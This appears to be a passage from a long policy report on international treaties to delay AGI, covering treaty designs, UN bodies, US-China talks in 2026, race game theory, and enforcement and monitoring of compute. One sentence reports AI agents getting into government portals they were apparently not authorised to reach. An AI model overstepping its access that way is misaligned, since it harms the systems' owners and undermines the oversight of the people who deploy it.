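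The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise between a veto and an automatic rule. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds all members without a new round of ratification. This has let governments tighten the rules as the science improved. In an AI treaty, though, a two-thirds vote could overrule the two countries with nearly all the compute, which would probably refuse to join on those terms.

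### What members gain

MIRI thinks the main benefit of a treaty is that it would stop anyone from building a superintelligence that kills everyone. Governments that don't believe in that danger would need other reasons to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on countries that still refuse.

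Plan A offers other countries more. In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these create, but little say. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says the plan doesn't strictly need them, because no other country can do much with AI. He may be right about 2029, but a country that expects no real vote has less reason to let inspectors in, and better algorithms will eventually make more countries capable of cheating.

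The Montreal Protocol combined pressure with rewards. Members stopped buying the banned chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so a country that stayed out would lose access to most of the market. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and money from a special fund. Every country eventually joined.

The same trade rule would be powerful for chips, since a country outside the treaty would have trouble getting any from Nvidia and TSMC. It would have less effect on a large country with its own chip industry, which is another reason China has to be among the first members.

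The bigger difference is that industry found substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, and some of the largest producers expected to profit from selling them. AI companies would have no substitute for frontier training. They could sell more of today's AI, with help from a generous treaty, but they would still be giving up what their investors are paying for.

### Shorter drafts and a joint laboratory

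Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would also cap training compute, but it is simpler and short enough to read in one sitting. It leaves much of verification and enforcement, the parts most likely to divide governments, to later negotiations.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Above a compute threshold, developers would need audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would therefore delay developers little if AI turned out to be safe, which makes it easier to accept than a ban. But the institutes would have a very hard job, because to pause development they would have to order their own countries' leading developers to stop on the basis of disputed evidence.

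*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposed a secure international laboratory that alone could develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Companies and countries would then have nobody to race against, but the members would still need to find hidden chips and check what known ones were being used for, as they would under a cap.

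A joint laboratory delays AGI only if its members tell it to go slowly. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI, so they would rather stop the work than move it to a joint laboratory. In 1946 the US proposed a comparable arrangement, in which an international authority would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the US would have kept its bombs until the controls were working and no country could have vetoed punishments for violations. The Chinese government would have similar worries if it were asked to join a laboratory while American companies were still ahead.

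### What existing bodies can do

| Body | What it can do now | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess the evidence and publish reports | Demand data from companies or set limits |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments together to talk | Adopt binding rules |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Promote wider access to technology | Regulate developers |
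| Council of Europe convention | State shared principles on human rights and democracy | Bind members fully until it takes effect |
| Network of national AI institutes | Share test methods and run joint tests | Enter a company or stop a training run |

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the 40-member scientific panel had just warned that policymakers might get the evidence they need too late to act. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The UN then launched a commission whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE.

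The Dialogue could become more useful without any new powers. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) proposes that it choose a few tasks, put named people in charge of each and report on a fixed schedule. It also suggests borrowing from the UN's regular reviews of each country's human rights record. Such reviews might embarrass a government into keeping its promises, but they wouldn't reveal a hidden data centre.

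The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the US, the UK, Canada and Japan have signed it. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. By September 2026 only the EU had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Signatories must already avoid defeating the convention's purpose. Once it takes effect, a conference of members will interpret it and monitor how they apply it, but won't be a court or have the power to impose penalties.

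The convention would do almost nothing to delay AGI, even if fully ratified, because a company could train a model of any size without breaching it. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet in use, and it lets members exempt national security work.

The network of national AI institutes began in November 2024. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the US and the UK but not China. The members have the technical staff that most UN bodies lack, and they have already tested models together. But each institute has only the access that its own country's law or the companies allow. Giving the network the pausing power that Scholefield and colleagues propose would require new laws in every member country.

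The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but the US and China can each veto them. At the Council in September, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI. Many people want to copy the IAEA, which has inspectors and experience, but its mandate covers nuclear technology, not data centres.

In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a new body of its own, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that China's top diplomat later said the country was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation. Nobody has given that organisation power to inspect or limit frontier training.

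### Proposals from autumn 2026

International lawyers and diplomats produced a burst of ideas after the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. On 16 September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under Barack Obama.

Ten days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention, which would set general principles and create institutions but leave detailed limits for later. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports that he also wanted a body to set technical standards, and named the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. He thinks it is too late to call for a halt, so his convention would serve more to make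 AI safer than to delay it.

A framework convention can lead to binding limits quickly, or it can take more than a decade. Governments agreed on one for the ozone layer in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. They agreed on one for climate change in 1992, but the first binding cuts, in the Kyoto Protocol, didn't take effect until 2005. The ozone negotiators had few producers to deal with and a clear replacement for the product, whereas AI has few producers but no replacement.

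An opinion piece, The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, prefers several layers to a single treaty:

- binding national law wherever frontier developers work
- agreed levels of capability that trigger tests before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents across borders
- a scientific body to establish shared facts
- inspections based on monitoring compute, for the most capable systems only

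Only the last of these would need anything like MIRI's or Plan A's inspectors, so governments could start on the others sooner. According to the piece, 20 countries and the EU have called for something similar, but the US, China and India haven't signed.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that doesn't depend on the two largest powers acting first. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies tested models before release and accepted independent audits. That could give a middle-sized country real influence, but mostly over the release of finished models. These countries would have more leverage to slow training through what they supply, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory.

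The legal scholar Lee Jae-min (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks a general agreement could take years and argues that emergency channels may be the most governments can agree on until then. Lee welcomes the one the US and China announced in September. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it does not limit what either side builds.

The UN's experience supports his view of the timing. The UN began talks on state behaviour in cyberspace in 2004 and produced eleven voluntary rules in 2015. According to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, it has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and the effort to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a compute limit chosen at the start of ten years of talks would be about 59,000 times too high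 by the end.

### Reaching a treaty in stages

MIRI envisions governments adopting its draft in stages. In the first, the US and China would promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips and research at home, and begin work on verification. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and periodically disclose what their most important systems can do. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to check compliance. Other countries would join after that.

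Testing verification methods together has worked before. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US put off ratifying the treaty, largely because of doubts about measuring the other side's explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site with their own instruments. The US ratified the treaty in 1990, and it took effect that year. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar test at one data centre, with each side trying to hide a small training run from the other's equipment.

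A trial like that wouldn't require either government to accept a limit, and it would show both how much cheating their inspectors could catch. The 16-year delay is also a warning. Nuclear explosions were as easy to measure in 1988 as in 1974, but if governments take that long to test equipment for detecting AI training runs, those runs may no longer need a large data centre.

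## Bringing the United States, China and others to agree

A government will sign a treaty only if it expects to do better inside it than outside. That depends on how dangerous the government thinks advanced AI is and whether it believes its rivals will really stop.

### Two games

Suppose countries A and B must each choose whether to race to superintelligence or stop until somebody knows how to build it safely. Building it first and safely is worth 100 points, coming second is worth nothing, and each country loses 200 points if there is a catastrophe. If both stop, each has an even chance of winning later without the danger, which is worth 50 points on average. A country that races alone wins unless it causes a catastrophe. If both race, they are equally likely to win, but either can cause a catastrophe.

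If each racer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected points are as follows, with A's first.

| Risk of 10% | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 50, 50 | −20, 70 |
| A races | 70, −20 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Country A does better by racing whatever country B does. It gets 70 points instead of 50 if B stops, and 2.5 instead of −20 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2.5 points each, though both would get 50 if they stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop gives little assurance here because each country gains by breaking it.

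The next table raises the risk to 18% and leaves everything else the same.

| Risk of 18% | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 50, 50 | −36, 46 |
| A races | 46, −36 | −32, −32 |

Now A does best by stopping if B stops, and by racing if B races, so each country will stop if it is sure the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 16.7%. Above 20%, a country should stop even if the other races, because joining the race would add more danger than its chance of winning is worth.

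Some researchers think the real race is already a stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about surviving. Those assumptions might lead the US to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that, under them, a race could bring a war between great powers, a loss of control over the AI and the undermining of liberal democracy, so rational governments should prefer to stop together. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that cooperation and deterrence both reduce the risks, and so raises the value of mutual restraint in its payoff table from 3 to 5, above the value of racing alone. The scores are the paper's own judgements, though, and a government that scored the outcomes differently could be in a prisoner's dilemma.

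### How beliefs about risk and the lead change the game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model of two states, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They found four possible situations:

- If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause.
- If both fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
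- In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other sees a chance to overtake and races.

The last case suggests that a long American lead may not make a deal easy. If A in the example above has an 80% chance of winning after a joint stop, because it keeps its lead, then A will accept a joint stop at any risk above 6.7%, but B will refuse unless the risk is above 26.7%. This exaggerates B's incentive to keep going, since it assumes that B would certainly overtake A if only A stopped. Still, to agree, the country that is behind needs either a greater fear of AI or something in return for accepting second place.

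Countries are also more willing to stop when they have less to gain from winning. If the loser still got half the prize, two evenly matched countries would accept a joint stop at any risk above 8.3%, half the original figure. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause more stable. In their model, doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence have a similar effect, because neither side is confident of winning. AI progress could therefore make a deal harder to reach, even as it makes people more afraid, by convincing governments that superintelligence can be built.

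The paper cites open letters and opinion polls, many from 2023, as evidence that fear is growing. But presidents decide whether to sign treaties, and Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. China's cyberspace regulator sounds more worried. Its updated safety framework, Mint reports, stresses the need to watch for progress that outruns people's ability to keep control. But the Chinese government rejects a slowdown, so it may believe the danger is real but small, far off or manageable without stopping.

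### Why openness can make a state less safe

Even governments in a stag hunt, where each would stop if the other did, need a way to check that the other has stopped. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the difficulty of checking is what usually prevents arms control. A state must reveal enough to show that it is keeping the agreement, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it. For some weapons no level of openness meets both conditions, so both states keep arming even though stopping would save them money.

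After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had to look for banned weapons at sites that also held military secrets. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. A government that remembers this has a sensible reason to refuse inspectors even if it is complying with the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman wrote about weapons, and only part of their argument clearly applies to AI. A chip inventory would list the locations of computing sites, and an enemy could use that list to choose targets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts these locations as potentially strategic information. Sealed rooms and hashed records would keep the computers' activity secret but would not hide their locations.

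Another danger is that competitors who know too much about each other's progress may spend less on safety, according to earlier work cited by Roussel and colleagues. *Against racing to AGI* argues, however, that limited, agreed forms of checking are unlikely to increase the risk of military conflict. That is plausible for a few declared data centres, but less so for inspections on demand at military sites.

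### What the two governments have agreed

Neither government appears to have published a signed text on AI. The available information comes from official summaries and officials' comments to reporters, which are weaker evidence of a commitment than a signed text would be.

| Date in 2026 | Point | Who has stated it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A government dialogue on AI | Both governments | Its agenda |
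| September | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident |
| 10 November | Exchanging methods for testing models before release | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as something he expected | Whether China agreed |
| 19 November | Keeping AI under human control | Xi, in China's official account | What either side must do |
| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, to NBC | What "minimum" means |
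| 20 November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, to CNBC | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

The US-China dialogue on AI began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A Chinese spokesman later confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start it, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A race between the two governments is a different problem, and they can cooperate against criminals without limiting their own developers.

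At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi gave the talks more structure. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI in general, with another exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

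Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. Officials were still working out the details in November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

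### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, presents this as Xi's own view, not a joint decision. The only joint plan it mentions that might later include AI is one for "strategic stability", which the two sides agreed to draw up.

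Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he told the APEC leaders that the US opposed any "globalist" regulation that might control or hold back the technology and wouldn't allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine reports. He accepted that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. The two positions are compatible if he has in mind a private understanding with Xi, but they leave little room for an international inspectorate.

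Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't include this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

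Joe Biden and Xi made an earlier version of this promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts. Bessent's version is broader but less well documented. Neither would delay AGI, because both concern how armed forces use AI rather than how developers build it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump says Xi plans to come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AsiaOne expects that tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will still need to be settled there.

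### Why China rejects a slowdown

When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry in September about American calls to slow frontier AI, its spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back with technological barriers and shut it out of global AI governance.

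The accusation has some merit. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports to China as well as a slower pace, and NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* observes that this ties AI safety to the competition between the two countries. To Beijing, a plan in which everyone slows down while China gets fewer chips looks like a plan to keep China second. China is in the position of country B in the example with the 80% leader.

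Chinese experts gave a second reason at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. This is quite close to the Trump administration's position, so neither government is now asking the other to stop.

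China's stated preference for cooperation is still useful to a negotiator, because a government that has publicly called for shared rules would find it a little harder to refuse to discuss them. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What could change their minds

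Each inducement that negotiators might offer changes a different number in the payoff tables.

**Shared access to models** makes losing less harmful. In the example with a 10% risk, two evenly matched countries would do best to stop if the loser were guaranteed half the prize. The guarantee would be hard to believe. After the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, China would want something that Washington couldn't withdraw by letter, such as a copy of the weights on Chinese soil. American officials would then worry about what China did with the copy.

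**Security guarantees** help a country that stops developing AGI while its rival continues. They are useful in a stag hunt, where countries race mainly because they fear being left behind. They don't solve a prisoner's dilemma on their own, because each country would still gain by racing alone. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them to smaller states. Some of these states may distrust such promises, because Russia invaded Ukraine after Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for 1994 assurances from Russia, the US and Britain.

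The US could offer China chips in return for agreeing to a treaty, but China may want them less than it did. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent says there has been "a paucity of orders" as China builds its own industry. To interest Beijing, the US would probably have to offer better chips or relax its 16 November rule on renting chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to that rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Selling chips for inference in monitored data centres would fit best with a treaty that limits training.

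**Sanctions** make racing less attractive. In the 10% example, a penalty worth more than 20 points turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and one worth more than 22.5 makes stopping the best choice whatever the other country does. The US and China are the only countries that can impose a penalty that large on each other, and they have tried to do so through trade. They reached their 2025 truce on tariffs and rare earths within weeks of an American threat to impose a 100% tariff. In return for China's concessions, the US rolled back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies and halved one tariff, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). Each country can hurt the other enough to make it negotiate, but neither seems willing to endure the economic damage for long.

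**A serious accident** would raise the US and Chinese governments' estimates of the risk. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did something similar for nuclear weapons, and the US and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline the following June and a partial test ban in August. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a weaker effect so far. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and the US and China have since agreed to tell each other about incidents, but not to limit development. An accident could also make things worse if one government mistook it for an attack or decided it had to build stronger AI to defend itself. Nobody can plan on an accident happening, but governments can have a draft agreement ready for the weeks after one.

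### States that hold part of the supply chain

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control steps in chipmaking that neither the US nor China can yet replace. None of the five has a frontier developer to rival the American ones, but their governments still have a lot of influence, because the world's stock of compute would soon stop growing if they stopped supplying the US and China.

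The countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines would have trouble using a boycott to bring about a treaty. Export controls already keep TSMC's best chips and ASML's EUV machines out of China, so a boycott would mainly hurt the US and help China catch up. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on the US for their defence, and US rules on foreign-made goods let the American government retaliate against their companies. Companies such as TSMC and SK Hynix would also lose their best customers. Developers could keep training models on existing chips for years.

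A smaller threat might work better. These governments could refuse to supply any new data centre, in any country, that doesn't accept monitoring. They would lose few sales if owners agreed, and inspectors would start with the newest and most powerful sites. The governments could also offer China a gradual return of access in exchange for inspections, but the US would have to agree to that.

Larger powers can settle much of a middle-sized country's dispute between themselves, as the United States and China did over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia in autumn 2025, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. The White House then announced, as part of its own trade deal with Xi, that China would take steps to let shipments resume.

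Other countries could fairly complain that an AI treaty would do the same on a much larger scale. Under Plan A they would get no real vote, and MIRI's draft lets the US and China each veto changes to the rules. Diplomacy in 2026 is already moving in this direction. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the US had stripped down the G20's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

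The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that some countries might resent an unequal AI treaty enough to reject it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to other members. India called this discriminatory, never joined and tested its own weapons. But nearly every other country did join, partly because the treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power and committed the five to work towards disarmament. An AI treaty could include a comparable commitment by holding the US and China to the same training cap as everyone else. MIRI's draft does this, so it is fairer than a deal that lets two countries keep building while the rest wait.

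### Is agreement realistic?

Sceptics of an agreement can point to almost everything the two presidents have said on the subject. Trump rejects international regulation, Beijing rejects a slowdown, and Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think-tank, that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cites Alibaba's chief executive, who in September 2025 announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment.

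The two governments' different approaches to negotiation also make a sudden breakthrough unlikely. China's diplomats expect to negotiate results at length before leaders meet, while Trump puts more weight on symbolism and his personal relationship with Xi, according to a CNN analysis carried in Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*. The trade boards they set up in May cover goods that are easier to agree on, but not AI, advanced chips or export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

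Others reply that small steps have to come first. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* includes the view that the May summit's start on building institutions was a profound achievement that drew little attention. Fudan University (2026) also sees a more pragmatic framework for talks and promising long-term prospects. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent warns against "illusions" about the countries' differences but also expects new areas of risk management as AI advances.

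Small steps, such as setting up a working hotline, can help governments reach a larger agreement if they think they are in a stag hunt, where each country prefers to stop as long as its rival does too. Each kept promise then makes the next one easier to believe. If they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will stop still does better by racing. An agreement then requires changing the payoffs or the leaders' beliefs about them.

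Of the steps now under discussion, exchanging testing methods seems the most likely to change governments' beliefs. If American and Chinese engineers ran the same tests on their own models and both found dangerous behaviour, each government would hear about it from its own experts rather than from a competitor with something to gain. Each side might also learn from the results how close the other was to AGI, which could speed up the race. The engineers could reduce that risk by sharing the tests and the safety results but not the capability scores.

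The 1963 nuclear test ban suggests what a first real limit on AI might look like. It covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a limit on very large new data centres, which satellites can already see. It would do nothing about existing chips or better algorithms, but neither the United States nor China would have to let in the other's inspectors.

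## Enforcing the agreement and deciding when it ends

An agreement to delay AGI will hold only if each member expects the others to notice cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. The members also need a way to end the agreement, because governments will hesitate to accept limits that nobody can lift.

### Responses to a breach

This table runs from the mildest response to the most severe.

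| Response | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on demand | Shows whether a suspicion is right | Staff may have time to erase evidence |
| Sanctions | Make cheating expensive | They work slowly, and large economies can endure them |
| Loss of chips | Takes away the means to cheat | Somebody has to seize or disable the chips |
| Resumed development | Stops the cheat from getting ahead | Brings back the race |
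| Sabotage | Delays the project without open war | The damage is hard to predict |
| Force | Destroys the data centre | Could start a war between nuclear powers |

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an accused member would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. If the Executive Council approved an inspection, the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would stop staff from removing the chips, but they could still erase the data on them. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

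Scher and colleagues would let members take "protective actions" as a last resort. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

The draft makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. The US or China can veto an inspection, but any member with "credible evidence" may attack first and have the council review the attack afterwards. Drafters should make inspection easier than attack, so that a government can always inspect a site before deciding whether to destroy it.

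Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for these attacks. The US and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The US and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested one in 2006, the UN imposed sanctions, which didn't stop its nuclear programme. China and the US both have large nuclear arsenals, so these precedents are of little use for judging how either could punish the other.

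### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state expects sabotage, so none makes such a bid. The three argue that the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

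MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack. But MAIM requires a government to act before its rival has attacked anyone, based on intelligence about what a computer program might soon be able to do. If the government acts too early, it commits an act of war over an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits for proof, the AI may already be too capable to stop.

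Carrying out the threat could also lead to escalation. A government whose data centre is attacked may not know whether the attacker plans to stop there, and it may retaliate against the attacker's own data centres or armed forces. Covert sabotage is less provocative, but it also deters less, because engineers may mistake it for a bug.

Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere, or the researchers' knowledge of how to train another model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. A successful strike might therefore delay a rival by four to twelve months if the rival could get new chips, and by longer if it couldn't.

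MAIM's threat is most believable against giant, visible data centres and weakest against small hidden projects, which would be the remaining concern under a treaty with good inspections. MAIM could discourage a government from openly abandoning an agreement, but it can't replace the search for hidden chips.

### Putting new chips within a rival's reach

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM. Each country builds its new data centres within the other's reach. Neither would need to bomb the other's territory, and both would know in advance which buildings they could lose.

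In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that if the deal collapsed, the world should return roughly to where it was before the deal, so the data centres built since then would have to be removed. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, and companies might otherwise race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when it began. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast.

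Even if the chips were destroyed, better algorithms would survive, and under Plan A they would already be public. Companies would also still have copies of models far better than those they started with, and could use them to help build the next ones.

The rival could also disable chips remotely. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that each country would control in the other's data centres, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the controls governments could use. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that need a licence several governments must keep renewing. Such a licence is probably harder to defeat than a kill switch, because an owner can block a shutdown signal by disconnecting the chips but can't easily forge a renewal. MIRI's draft requires neither, partly to keep its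 demands modest.

### How long is the response window?

The simplest way to stop one side from gaining by cheating is for the other side to resume development, but it must restart before the cheater overtakes it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time the other side has to restart and how that time changes during a pause.

Capability in his model runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying the leader. Copying closes a share δ of the gap G each month, so the follower's speed is

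a + δG

If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan takes two numbers from the AI Futures Project: the follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. In the simple formula, these numbers fit a follower that at first closes about a sixth of the original gap each month, with four-fifths of that progress coming from copying. It would draw level in six months if it kept up that pace, but it takes twice as long because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks.

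In the full model, *a* also grows. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. During a pause, both countries keep adding chips without using them to advance. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more hardware and catches up sooner. A project that starts after 24 months of a pause needs 5.74 months to catch up.

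### What would make both sides keep the deal

Gan then asks whether monitoring can make cheating unattractive at a price both countries will pay. He gives each country 1 point for surviving and up to 4 more for control over the future. If both pause, each expects half the control, faces a 10% risk of catastrophe and pays 0.2 for the delay:

0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

If both countries race, the risk is 40% and the cost is 0.8, so each gets a payoff of 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If one secretly advances undetected while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring, both race.

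Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a cheat, in findings per month, and *w* the response window. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A caught cheat ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which works out as mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring.

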